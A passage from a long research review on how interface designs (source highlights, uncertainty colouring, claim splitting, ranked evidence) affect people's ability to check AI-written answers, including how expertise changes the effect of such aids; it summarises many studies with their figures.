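| 90% | 78.2% | 81.5% | 28 | 45 |
| 99% | 78.8% | 84.2% | 3 | 5 |

Highlights raise overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. The gain comes entirely from correct answers that reviewers would otherwise have rejected, and reviewers accept more wrong answers with highlights however accurate the AI is. If the AI is right 90% of the time, highlights prevent about 51 wrongful rejections per 1,000 answers, let through about 17 more errors, and save about four hours of checking. Leaving the time aside, highlights are worth using at that accuracy only if accepting a wrong answer does less than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, and for a drug dose it usually does far more.

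Nguyen and colleagues made a similar calculation for 17 sets of test questions and estimated that highlights would raise overall accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points. For SpartQA, a spatial reasoning test on which the models did poorly, they estimated a loss of about two points. Both calculations assume that the small gain on correct answers is real. If it isn't, highlights lower overall accuracy no matter how often the AI is right, and their only benefit is the time saved.

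### Why matching colours can mislead

The researchers published four wrong answers that students had accepted when shown highlights. In one, a passage about an American football game described three fourth-quarter field goals by the same kicker, of 46, 19 and 37 yards. The model highlighted only the first two and answered that he had kicked two. A student who counted only the highlighted field goals would have agreed.

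The model made a different error in the fog problem, where it multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. The distances and times in its solution matched those in the question, but readers could not check the product this way because the question gave no figure for it. In a problem about the cost of a music festival, the model highlighted the right facts but did not subtract a youth club's contribution. The fourth answer counted the regions an uprising had spread to, but the question asked where it had started.

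In three of the four cases, the colours correctly showed where the facts came from, but the model used those facts incorrectly. A reader who takes matching colours as a sign that the whole answer is sound will miss such mistakes. Students without highlights might have accepted these answers too, so the examples only illustrate how the colours could mislead.

This fits the results for bad highlights in the sorting tasks. Highlighting the facts the AI used helps the reviewer find the facts that matter when the AI is right, but it can lead the reviewer to the same mistake when the AI is wrong, which is when the reviewer most needs help.

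### Highlighting doubtful text instead

Software can also highlight the parts of an answer that are most likely to be wrong. It might find them by using the probability the model gave each word, comparing several answers to the same question, or running a separate checker. This kind of highlight is a warning for the reviewer to look again, whereas a coloured fact in Highlighted Chain of Thought suggests that the statement has a source.

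In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) tested this with 120 people who used an AI search tool to compare cars. For each pair, participants had to choose the car with more cargo space relative to its length. One group saw answers without highlighting. A second saw numbers in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less, and a third also saw the other numbers in green. The first two comparisons were easy for the AI, and all three groups did well on them. In the third comparison, the AI's first answer often contained a wrong measurement.

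Accuracy on that comparison was 26% without colours, 53% with red only and 58% with red and green. The colours helped mainly by prompting people to ask the tool again. Among people who had asked for the whole comparison in one query, 15 of 31 with colours asked a useful follow-up question, up from 5 of 24 on the previous comparison. Only 2 of 19 without colours did so on either comparison.

The experiment's conditions favoured the highlights. The researchers had supplied the model with the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the third comparison, so asking again was likely to produce the right answer. They had also chosen an error in which the model had low confidence. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw colours chose the wrong car. The tool used GPT-3, which is now a very old model. The experiment did not test what people do when a wrong number is green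 or has no colour.

The choice of what to highlight matters. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), 30 programmers each corrected three pieces of AI-written code. One version of the tool highlighted code the model had given a low probability, and another highlighted code that most programmers in an earlier group had changed. The low-probability highlights often marked harmless words such as "class" and "return" and missed some obvious errors. Programmers took 9.58 minutes with those highlights, 9.28 with none and 8.61 with highlights based on earlier edits. Their code passed 30%, 38% and 50% of tests respectively, but these differences were not statistically significant.

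#### Translators checking a text against its source

Professional translators who correct machine translations work much like someone checking a summary, since both compare an AI text with a source in front of them. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights. Each of the others saw highlights based on other translators' corrections, a trained error detector, or the translation model's own uncertainty.

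The researchers had planted 13 serious errors, such as a missing "no" or two swapped numbers. Translators corrected 44% of them without highlights and 60% to 63% with highlights. The highlights based on uncertainty marked all 13 errors and the trained detector marked 62%, but translators corrected 60% with either, so professionals evidently don't always fix a marked error.

No kind of highlight made the translators consistently faster. Two thirds of those given highlights were slower on medical texts than when they later worked without them, and two thirds were faster on social media posts. The researchers suggest that translators may stop to check the terminology when a medical term is highlighted, while an awkward phrase in a post is quick to fix. This differs from the student experiment. Highlights that show where a fact came from may save time because they lead people to stop checking,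 whereas highlights that mark doubtful text give people more to check.

Most of the translators did not think the highlights helped them find errors, although the results suggest they did. Several found the highlights distracting because the marked words were often correct.

#### False alarms and missed errors

False alarms remain common in newer systems. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) examined 606 warnings from an automatic checker of AI answers about heart disease. Only 284 (47%) identified true hallucinations, 235 were mistakes by the checker, and most of the rest concerned differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. The researchers compared four set-ups of the system, and 56% of the items flagged in all four were true hallucinations, compared with 26% of those flagged in only one. An interface could use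 a stronger colour for warnings that recur across set-ups.

Automated checkers also miss errors, though perhaps fewer than their scores suggest. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) is a collection of AI texts in which people marked the hallucinated passages. A checker based on GPT-5-mini found at least part of 74.9% of 10,066 such passages. Another model classified 64% of the missed passages as mistakes by the human labellers. If that is right, the checker found about 89% of the true hallucinations.

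Suppose an answer has 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported, and a checker highlights nine of the unsupported claims and nine sound ones. A reviewer who checks only those 18 saves most of the work but can't catch the tenth unsupported claim.

### Do highlights draw attention away from other errors?

*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how sure a model is of each part of its answer, warns that readers may assume someone has checked any text that isn't highlighted. The risk is greatest for what the paper calls confident hallucinations. Some methods ask the model the same question several times and highlight the points on which its answers differ. If the model repeats a false claim every time, these methods treat the claim as certain and leave it unmarked.

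Experiments give mixed evidence for this warning, though it is plausible. Translators into Dutch who saw highlights based on other people's corrections changed 7% of the unmarked text in social media posts, while those without highlights changed 15% of the same text. The group with highlights also changed slightly less of the marked text (33% against 39%), so they may have been people who edit less. Translators into Italian changed more of the unmarked text with highlights (13%) than without (4%). Each figure comes from three translators.

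The planted errors allow a more direct comparison, because the trained detector left three of them unmarked in both languages. Translators without highlights corrected them in 100%, 17% and 0% of cases, while those who saw the detector's highlights elsewhere in the text corrected them in 50%, 33% and 25%. The translators with highlights did worse on one error and better on two, so the data don't show whether highlights made people overlook unmarked errors.

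The programmers left 87.1% of the unmarked code unchanged when the highlights were based on earlier edits, compared with 79.3% of all the code when they saw no highlights. Much of this difference is expected, because earlier programmers had rarely needed to change the unmarked code. The danger is clearer in one task, where the only highlight was on a stray "0". Deleting it was enough to pass every test, but the program still failed in a case that the tests did not cover.

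Researchers could test this by planting the same error in three versions of an answer: one with the error highlighted, one with only other text highlighted, and one with no highlights. If people miss the error more often when only other text is highlighted than when nothing is, the highlights draw attention away from it.

Omissions are harder to reveal, because a highlight in the answer can't mark something that isn't there. The summary of Mrs Hale's letter leaves out the new drug, furosemide, and the request to repeat her blood tests. If the interface colours only the lines of the letter that the summary used, the lines about the drug and the tests stay uncoloured, and a doctor who looks only at the colours will miss them. The interface could instead colour the lines that the summary did not use. This would show the doctor possible omissions, although in a long patient record most of them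 would be unimportant.

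## Dividing answers into claims and sorting the evidence

Even with links and highlights, the reviewer has to work out how many claims a sentence contains, and a doctor who confirms one claim may move on without checking the rest. Some tools therefore split each sentence into its claims, search the sources for passages that support or contradict each one, and display the results claim by claim.

### How the splitting and sorting work

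Two research prototypes divide AI answers about scientific papers into claims and sort the evidence for them. In *Attribution Gradients*, by Kambhamettu and colleagues, the reader clicks on a cited sentence to see its claims underneath. A language model writes these claims, with instructions that each must cover one proposition and make sense alone. The instructions include an example sentence saying that daily omega-3 improves older adults' thinking and reduces their inflammation. It becomes two claims, one for each effect, and both still specify daily omega-3 and older adults.

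The model then goes through every paper cited anywhere in the answer and copies out the passages that bear on each claim. It labels each passage as supporting or contradicting the claim, and as first-degree if the paper reports the evidence itself or second-degree if the paper cites another work for it. When the reader selects a claim, coloured bars show the number of passages of each kind. Clicking a bar lists the passages, and each passage opens in its paper next to a short explanation of how it relates to the claim.

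*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) splits both the papers and the answer into claims. A model extracts the papers' claims in advance. When a user asks a question, the system writes an answer, splits it into claims, and matches them with the paper claims relevant to the question. Teal cards show the matched paper claims, and red cards show relevant ones that the answer left out. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covered. If the summary of Mrs Hale's letter went through such a system, the new drug and the repeat blood tests should each get a red card.

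Splitting is meant to keep a reviewer or automatic checker from accepting a whole sentence when the evidence supports only part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found this mistake repeatedly when a model left a compound statement unsplit. It is also hard to search for evidence on compound statements. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that reports both a $50 billion stimulus and a fall in unemployment to 3.8%.

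Even so, splitting claims doesn't reliably improve automatic checkers. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports almost no change in accuracy for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller checkers, at two to four times the cost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a reason. On one dataset, splitting helped when each part came with its own evidence but made almost no difference when all the parts shared the same evidence. On another dataset, splitting without matching evidence made the results worse. If the same is true of people, a tool that splits a sentence but links every part to the same long page may not help them much.

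### Where each stage fails

Most splitting errors are small. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a checker for AI answers to veterinary questions, reports faults in 11 of 120 text segments checked by hand after splitting. Five claims had shifted slightly in meaning, three segments were not fully split, two claims contained a word such as "it" with nothing to refer to, and one segment produced uninformative claims. Correcting the faults barely changed the checker's scores.

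A claim that loses its context can be wrongly rejected. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) discusses a claim about John Smith's view of government regulations that no longer specifies which regulations. A checker might reject the claim after finding that he took the opposite view on AI or healthcare, even though nothing contradicts the original sentence. Splitting can also lower accuracy by introducing side issues. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that this was the main reason accuracy fell when numerical claims were broken into yes-or-no questions.

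The next stage, finding and labelling passages, made more errors in *Attribution Gradients*. A doctoral student checked all 113 passages that study participants might see, and agreed with every "contradicting" label but only 73.5% of the "supporting" ones. Nearly all the other "supporting" passages were on the right topic but contained no specific evidence for the claim. A reader who trusted the coloured bars would have counted about a third too many supporting passages. The check covered only passages the model had extracted, so it can't show how much contradicting evidence the model missed.

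The labels for first-degree evidence were less accurate. Only 36% of the supporting passages with that label contained original data or results, and another 40% were theory, synthesis or interpretation. Kambhamettu and colleagues point out that readers can often spot a mislabeled second-degree passage because it contains a visible citation.

PaperTrail's splitter found 88% of the claims that people had marked in a set of biomedical abstracts. It found 62% in a second collection, whose reference claims came from an older AI model and were probably less reliable. If the splitter misses a claim in a paper, the interface can't show that the answer omitted it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also warn that when the system flags a claim as unsupported, users can't easily tell whether the AI made a mistake or the available papers don't cover the point.

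A display that shows only supporting passages has a different problem, which is that it may lead readers to accept incorrect answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with AI advice. They also judged whether each source cited with the advice supported it. When they thought at least one did, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. But they resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise. The citations may not have caused the whole difference, since some physicians may have judged the sources more favorably because the advice had already convinced them. Contradicting passages would give readers a reason to hesitate, but they could also raise doubts about correct answers, as explanations for both sides did in the experiment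 by Si and colleagues.

### Small parts at the reader's own pace

Splitting an answer into claims resembles segmenting, a technique from multimedia learning research. The segmenting principle holds that people learn more from a lesson when it comes in small, meaningful parts and they decide when to move on. They can make sense of one part before the next begins, so they have less to hold in working memory at once. On average the benefit is small to medium, and learners take longer.

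Each part of a divided answer has to be a complete idea. *Five Strategies for Optimizing Instructional Materials* (Castro-Alonso, de Koning and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Boltz (1992) in which people watched a television miniseries with commercial breaks. Breaks in the middle of an idea harmed their memory of the plot, but breaks between ideas did not. A tool that separates a result from the conditions under which it holds may similarly confuse a reviewer.

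Castro-Alonso and colleagues discuss segmenting mainly for videos and animations, where information disappears before viewers have processed it. A written answer stays on the screen, and a reader can stop or go back. Segmenting therefore has less room to help, and the video results are weak evidence that it helps people check text.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 125 students, who each judged ten AI solutions to school maths problems. One group read each solution as plain text and judged 73.5% of them correctly. Another used buttons to move through each solution one step at a time, and judged 80.6% correctly. The step-by-step group took about five seconds less per solution, a difference that was not statistically significant.

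Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, more than any group did. The higher accuracy could therefore be partly due to greater suspicion. But students with the step-by-step version also found the faulty step more often (79.3% against 66.1%), which suspicion alone wouldn't explain.

It is less clear that the steps caused this, because the same version also had coloured numbers, a summary of the problem and a second panel that kept the question in view. A version that laid out the solution as lines of code had those features but did not show one step at a time, and students did at least as well with it (82.5%). The statistics also need some caution, because Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, which is probably a copying mistake.

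Evidence can also be divided into sentences and ranked. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had a model rank the sentences that might settle a claim. The model chose each sentence based on those already listed, so that each would add something new. One claim was that the album "Telos" was by a band formed in New York City. To refute it, a reader needs one sentence naming the band and another giving Indianapolis as the place it formed, so a third sentence that only names the band again would not help.

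Five computer science students checked 100 claims. In one condition, they read sentences from a ranked list one at a time and stopped when they had seen enough. In the comparison condition, they saw a fixed set of sentences that a model had selected.

| | Ranked, one at a time | Fixed selection |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 94% | 74% |
| Wrong verdict | 1% | 3% |
| Undecided | 5% | 23% |
| Sentences read | 2.48 | 3.85 |

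Almost all of the gain came from claims that students could not decide with the fixed selection, probably because it often lacked a sentence they needed. The ranked list let them keep reading. The study therefore shows the value of keeping all the evidence available more clearly than the value of small parts. Every claim in the study also had evidence that settled it. With an unsupported claim, such as the one about Mrs Hale's allergies, a reviewer would have had to read the whole list or give up.

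### Attribution Gradients: a better grasp of the evidence

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested their interface with 15 doctoral, medical and master's students, nearly all of whom had read more than 20 papers. Each student did two 10-minute tasks, one with the new interface and one with ChatDOC, a chatbot that answers questions about papers and links to passages in them. Both tools used the same papers. In each task, students reviewed the evidence for a single claim as if preparing to explain it to a colleague. One task was about how recommendation algorithms affect people's preferences, and the other was about ChatGPT's effect on the diversity of ideas.

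Students then rewrote the claim from memory to fit the evidence they had seen. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average grade of 4.00 with the new interface and 2.87 with the chatbot. The new interface's claims also scored higher for faithfulness to the evidence (4.00 against 2.87) and for factual correctness (4.13 against 3.07), though they did not contain significantly more evidence. The differences are large relative to the spread of grades, but they come from one grader, 15 students and two topics.

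The students also saw ten pieces of evidence and said whether each had appeared in their sources. They got 51.3% right with the new interface and 17.3% with the chatbot. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that this test favoured their tool, because they had picked the items from its list of passages. The scoring also widened the gap, because "I don't recall" counted as wrong, and students gave that answer 60% of the time after using the chatbot and 39% after using the new interface. If a student had never come across an item with the chatbot and honestly answered "no", that usually counted as wrong too. The low chatbot score therefore reflects which evidence the students had seen more than how well they remembered it.

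The clearest difference in behaviour was that students went to the papers more often with the new interface. They opened a passage in its source a median of 20 times, whereas with the chatbot they opened a median of two papers. One student said that scrolling through the chatbot's answers "funneled me into agreement". The new interface also made contradicting evidence easier to find by giving it its own coloured bar. Seven students filtered for it, while only two asked the chatbot for any. Eight students included evidence on both sides in a rewritten claim, six of them with the new interface.

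The interface can also show second-degree evidence. Suppose a passage says that people who use AI have less varied ideas, and cites another study for this. One click shows up to three passages from the cited study directly under the first. Twelve of the 15 students used this feature. The researchers could include only 74.5% of the cited studies, even after looking some up by hand, so students could not always trace a claim to the original result.

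The study tested all these features together, so it can't show how much the splitting contributed. It measured what students learned about the evidence and included no planted errors for them to catch. Kambhamettu and colleagues asked how strongly the evidence justified the claim, the question closest to a reviewer's verdict, but reported no results for it.

### PaperTrail: less trust, but no measurable change in editing

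Martin-Boyle and colleagues recruited 26 researchers at NASA, who took part without pay. Each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words and had roughly 20 minutes per draft. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. While editing, participants could question an AI chat about the papers. In one task, the chat's answers came with PaperTrail's claims and cards. In the other, participants could click a sentence in an answer to see the source text behind it.

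With PaperTrail, participants' trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. They also rated the interface as less usable (4.48 against 5.05). Their reliance on the drafts was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers calculated reliance from the amount of editing:

reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ words in the longer version)

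Word edits are the smallest number of additions, deletions and replacements that turn the draft into the participant's final text. The count excludes common words such as "the" but includes "not". A score of 1 means the participant made no counted edits.

This formula measures how much of the draft remains, which is a poor guide to whether anyone checked it. If the formula counts 150 words in a draft and the doctor corrects "halved" to "stopped", reliance is still 0.993. Changing "large" to "big" gives the same score. A participant who verifies every claim and finds nothing wrong scores 1, and so does one who accepts the draft without checking it. Someone who deletes half the draft because it is too long scores 0.5, even if they checked none of it.

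Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the measure can't distinguish passive acceptance from informed delegation. They also did not grade the final texts, so it is unknown whether using PaperTrail changed how many errors participants corrected.

PaperTrail also attached its claims and cards to the chat's answers, not to the draft that participants were editing. To check a sentence in the draft, participants had to ask the chat about it, look at the cards for the reply, and apply the result to the draft themselves. The chat answered prepared questions instantly but took about 90 seconds to answer a new one, and participants sent only about four messages per task. Seeing flaws in the chat's answers could easily lower participants' trust in the AI without showing them which sentence of the draft to change.

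### Why the two results differ

| | Attribution Gradients | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Review one claim, then rewrite it from memory | Edit a 300-word draft |
| Time | 10 minutes | About 20 minutes |
| Shown at once | One claim, with passages on request | Task, chat and cards in three panels |
| Main outcome | Quality of the rewritten claim | Trust, confidence and amount of editing |

The students had ten minutes for one claim. A 300-word draft could easily contain 20 claims, which leaves about a minute for each, including any time spent waiting for the chat. More than half of the NASA participants mentioned the lack of time, and one said this made them depend on the AI more.

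The reward for effort also differed. Students who had to rewrite a claim from memory needed to read the evidence and could use what they read immediately. The NASA researchers started with a finished draft on an unfamiliar topic and could submit it unchanged without penalty. The cost-benefit account by Vasconcelos and colleagues implies that few people in that position would check much, however good the tool.

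The amount of information on the screen probably mattered too. One NASA participant found PaperTrail cluttered on a small laptop, and its nested windows sometimes left room to read only a line or two at a time. The students had to click to see more, and they rated every feature of their interface at 6 or higher out of 7. PaperTrail's designers also intended to show an overview first and details on demand, so the two interfaces differed more in execution than in principle.

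The studies are hard to compare mainly because they measured different outcomes. If a participant made a draft much more accurate by changing five words, a grader would score it higher, but the result of PaperTrail's formula would barely change. The two results are therefore compatible. Dividing answers into claims and sorting the evidence can help people understand what the sources contain, at least when they have a reason to read them. Neither study shows whether it helps people reject unsupported claims.

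### Omissions and false connections

A list of an answer's claims, like highlights in the answer, can't show what the answer leaves out. *TriQua* (2026) notes a related problem in automatic scoring, where short answers can get inflated scores because they make fewer claims.

PaperTrail's red cards show omissions but don't rank them by importance, so the reviewer must decide which ones matter. There are many, because a short answer has to leave out most of the relevant claims in four long papers. The study did not examine whether participants added any of the missing information to their drafts.

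Splitting can also hide a false connection between true claims. Suppose the summary read "The ward stopped her lisinopril because she was breathless." A system might split this into "The ward stopped her lisinopril" and "She was breathless." The letter supports both claims, but the ward stopped the drug because of her potassium. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) has a category for a similar failure, in which evidence supports a claim locally but the context or a missing condition defeats it.

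Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test from such cases. They took 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, had a model break each into events, and shuffled the order. The model then wrote a fluent new summary in which every event was true but the sequence was wrong. In one original summary, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. In the shuffled version, her evening with John seems to provoke the violence.

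When GPT-4o-mini verified small facts one by one, it did no better than chance at telling true summaries from shuffled ones (50.5%, where guessing gives 50%), but it reached 64.2% when it judged each summary as a whole. Stronger models would probably do better on whole summaries, but they could not fix a method that ignores order. Zheng and colleagues improved on the fact-by-fact methods with a checker that also verifies the sequence of events.

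They tested only automatic checkers. A person who checks a list of claims has usually read the answer first, and may remember that it said "because". But if the list shows two supported claims and none about the reason, nothing prompts the doctor to check the reason. A splitter could reduce this risk by listing the connection as a separate claim, such as "Breathlessness was the reason for stopping lisinopril." The doctor would then look for the reason in the letter and find the potassium result.

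## Which layout findings should hold for expert reviewers

Most of the people in these layout experiments knew little about the subject matter. The reviewers who checked coloured answers for Nguyen and colleagues, for example, were undergraduate and graduate students. A physician checking a summary of a hospital letter knows far more. Educational psychologists have found that help which benefits beginners can do nothing for people with more knowledge, or even harm them, an effect they call expertise reversal.

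### How help becomes a burden

Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, traces the effect to long-term memory. Experts store their knowledge as schemas, organised structures that let them treat many details as a single item. A physician who reads that the ward stopped Mrs Hale's lisinopril because her potassium had risen sees one familiar event, since physicians know that drugs of this type can raise potassium. A layperson has to hold each detail in working memory and work out how they are connected. A sentence of explanation can give the layperson the connection that the physician already knows.

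The physician doesn't need that sentence but can't easily skip it, because they have to read it to find out that it contains nothing new. They then have to match it with what they already know, which takes up working memory for no benefit.

The idea of expertise reversal grew out of the redundancy effect, which Chandler and Sweller described in 1991. If a diagram makes sense alone, people learn more from it without a text that repeats its content, because relating the two takes effort. In expertise reversal, the text repeats what the reader already knows, so experts can find a text redundant even when novices need it.

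Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller tested this on trainees whose knowledge they built up over several weeks. In a 1998 study of electrical wiring diagrams, trainees at first learned best when the explanations were inside the diagram. After intensive training, they learned more from the diagram alone and found it easier. In 2000, the researchers found the same reversal with spoken explanations of an animated engineering diagram. The table shows the effect of adding the explanation, on the same scale that Cenkci and Schroeder used for page layouts. A negative value means people did better without the explanation.

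| Explanation added to the diagram | Beginners | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a wiring diagram (troubleshooting test) | 1.67 | −0.44 |
| Text in a wiring diagram (fault-finding test) | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Narration of an animated diagram | 1.18 | −0.62 |

Reviewers of AI answers mostly compare text with text, and Kalyuga describes a similar result for text alone. Yeung and colleagues (1998) gave readers a passage with definitions of difficult words, placed either above each word or in a glossary at the end. Fifth-grade pupils understood the passage better with the definitions above the words (an effect of 0.30), but university students understood it better with the glossary (−0.53). The university students presumably knew most of the words already, so the definitions within the text interrupted their reading, while a glossary at the end was easy to ignore.

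A meta-analysis of 60 studies by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025), with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 participants, found a smaller average effect than the wiring study did. According to Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, learners with low prior knowledge did better with more support (d = 0.505), and learners with high prior knowledge did better with less (d = −0.428). This means the average beginner with more support scores higher than about 69% of beginners with less, and the average advanced learner with less support scores higher than about 67% of those with more. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, so it may also be weaker for reviewers who work with prose.

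"Expert" has a narrow meaning in this research. Kalyuga uses it for anyone who can do one specific kind of task fluently, and notes that even preschool children can be experts at folding paper. The experts in the wiring study had a few weeks of training. The results show what happens when people already know the content of an explanation, but they don't directly show how a physician with twenty years of experience would react to a page layout.

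The reversal also has exceptions. Lee and colleagues (2006), whose work Kalyuga reviews, added icons such as a burner for temperature to a simulation of gases. When students had to consider two quantities at once, the icons helped only those with little knowledge and hindered the others. With three quantities, they helped everyone. In an experiment with 136 university students, *Rethinking pre-training* (Gorbunova, Kapuza and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of providing a glossary and concept maps before problem solving. This preparation reduced extraneous load even for students who knew the subject well. Beginners don't always benefit from help either. *Training for Coherence Formation When Learning From Text and Picture* found that lessons in how to combine text and pictures improved recall only for learners with enough prior knowledge, and could hinder the rest.

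### Experts who verified what they expected

Expertise can also affect when people should see related information. Khacharem, Trabelsi and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Temporal Contiguity and Expertise on Acquisition of Tactical Movements*, showed filmed basketball plays with spoken commentary to 20 professional players and 20 students who had never played a team sport in a club. Each person saw a play in each of five arrangements. After seeing each play once, they rebuilt it by dragging symbols onto an empty court.

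| Arrangement | Experts' average score | Novices' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Video and commentary together | 75.1 | 58.8 |
| Short pieces, commentary before video | 83.3 | 52.6 |
| Short pieces, video before commentary | 81.6 | 47.9 |
| Whole commentary, then whole video | 67.3 | 35.0 |
| Whole video, then whole commentary | 64.2 | 28.5 |

Novice players did best when video and commentary ran together, while expert players did best when the two alternated in short pieces. Khacharem and colleagues suggest that the experts used one piece to form a picture of the play and the next to check it. A reviewer who reads a claim, forms an expectation and then looks at the source does something similar. But the researchers did not test this explanation, and the video never contradicted the commentary, so the players had no errors to find.

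Experts knew enough to remember the commentary on one phase of play until the video began, but they still did badly when they had to remember the whole commentary, which covered four phases. The reversal was partial, because experts scored about the same on questions about the play with short pieces as with video and commentary together. The reported statistics also imply that only 17 of the 20 experts were included in the analysis.

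### From learning to checking

Learning experiments test what people remember or can apply after the material is taken away, whereas a reviewer has the claim and the evidence available throughout and has to notice where they disagree. A layout that helps with one of these tasks can hinder the other. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) similarly distinguishes how well people perform with AI help from what they can later do without it.

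Memory is a particularly poor measure of how well experts work. *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* notes that medical students sometimes recall specific cases better than experienced doctors do, though nearly everyone would trust the doctors' diagnoses more. Physicians who remember less of a letter because of its layout may still catch every error in its summary.

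One experiment in Kalyuga's review measured something closer to checking. When McNamara and colleagues (1996) added explanations to a science text, readers with high knowledge did worse on questions that required problem solving or inference, but better on questions about what the text stated. A reviewer mainly needs to know what the text states, which is a reason to expect added text to do less harm in checking, although these readers also answered from memory.

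Redundancy also works differently in checking. A learner wastes effort comparing a diagram with text that repeats it, but a reviewer's task is to make that kind of comparison. If the summary and the letter both state that the ward stopped lisinopril, the repetition shows that the claim has support. Even a physician who knows a lot about lisinopril needs the letter to confirm what the ward did on 5 March.

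Knowing a field is different from knowing a document. Mrs Hale's family doctor knows the pharmacology but hasn't read the letter, whereas the ward doctor who wrote it knows both. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this difference with a study in which 20 professionals had half an hour to build a model with an AI agent that would predict which employees would leave a company. The dataset did not record who had left, as the written brief stated. Afterwards, 3 of the 8 participants with more data science expertise and 5 of the other 12 could not say whether the dataset contained that record.

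On five questions about their own work, the experts averaged 51% and the others 22%. Two experts and none of the others realised that their model was circular. The AI had invented the missing record from the same data it then used for prediction. But three experts scored zero. The low-scoring experts had left nearly all the work to the AI, and one ran out of time before reviewing the result. Expertise helped those who looked at what the AI had done, and it likewise can't help a reviewer with a passage they never read.

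Knowledge can also lead a reviewer to accept an unsupported claim. Suppose the summary stated that lisinopril had raised Mrs Hale's potassium. The letter says only that the ward stopped the drug because her potassium had risen. A physician could infer the cause without noticing that the letter doesn't state it, while a layperson might look for it in the letter and find it missing. The claim is plausible, but a reviewer judging whether the letter supports it should flag it.

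Experts in a field may not know how AI systems fail. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes domain experts who devised deliberate tests for AI answers about research papers but tended to overlook problems with the citations. The researchers suspect that many of the experts didn't know that models invent citations, and that there was too little time to verify them.

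### Predictions for experts who know the document and experts who don't

The table applies these arguments to four layout features. An expert counts as knowing the document if they have read it recently and remember its content. No published experiment seems to have compared such experts with colleagues new to the document, so all eight predictions are inferences, and only the last has been even partly tested.

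| Feature | Expert | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence beside the claim, compared with another tab | Knows the document | Catches many more errors in exact details | Catches as many with the evidence in a tab |
| | New to it | Saves time, and catches somewhat more errors | Takes as long with the evidence beside the claim |
| Highlighted passage | Knows the document | Saves little time, and a misleading highlight rarely causes an error | Accepts as many wrong claims because of misleading highlights as a colleague new to the document |
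| | New to it | Saves time, but a misleading highlight often causes an error | Accepts no more wrong claims with misleading highlights than with none |
| Answer split into claims | Knows the document | Takes longer and catches no more errors | Catches more errors with the list of claims |
| | New to it | Catches more wrong details but fewer false connections | Catches as many false connections with the list |
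| Added explanation | Knows the document | Takes longer and changes few verdicts | Accepts clearly more claims, right or wrong |
| | New to it | Accepts more right and more wrong claims | Gets better at telling them apart, with no change in threshold |

One experiment could test all of these findings on expert reviewers. Physicians would study half of a set of hospital letters, then the next day check AI summaries of all the letters, with errors deliberately added to the summaries. The experimenters would vary the evidence layout from summary to summary and record accuracy separately for correct and incorrect claims.

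When checking exact details, reviewers who already know a document probably need nearby evidence more than those who don't, although expertise reversal suggests they need it least. A physician who read the letter yesterday may not bother to open the tab, and memory is least reliable for single words and digits. A physician new to the letter has to open it anyway. The glossary experiment doesn't contradict this, because the university students didn't need the definitions, whereas a reviewer does need the evidence.

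*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* suggests controls for showing more or less text around the evidence, depending on how familiar the reader is with the field. It reports that participants understood that a sentence beginning "we employed 29,239 people" referred to Amazon, without needing the earlier mention of the company that the tool had included. Showing less text would spare experts some reading, but it could also hide an error. If "we" were a supplier quoted in Amazon's report, probably only someone who knew the document would notice.

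Signalling, such as highlighting, helps learners with little knowledge more than those with a lot, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Using commonly-available technologies to create online multimedia lessons*. Medical imaging is a closer parallel to checking evidence, because radiologists look for something visible in front of them. *Who could benefit the most from using a computer-aided detection system* compared how well people read mammograms with and without a computer marking suspicious areas. The stronger group of seven readers found 74.3% of masses without the marks and 73.3% with them, while the other thirteen readers improved from 63.1% to 68.2%. Both groups read faster with the marks. Scores varied a good deal within each group, so the five-point gain is uncertain.

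Experts may still benefit from computer help where they find the task hard. *Performance of Computer-Aided Diagnosis in Ultrasonography for Detection of Breast Lesions* compared one novice with one experienced reader. Across all lesions, computer help significantly improved only the novice's ability to tell harmful lesions from harmless ones, but for lesions of up to 2 cm it improved both readers' ability. With only one reader at each level, the difference could be due to the individuals rather than their experience.

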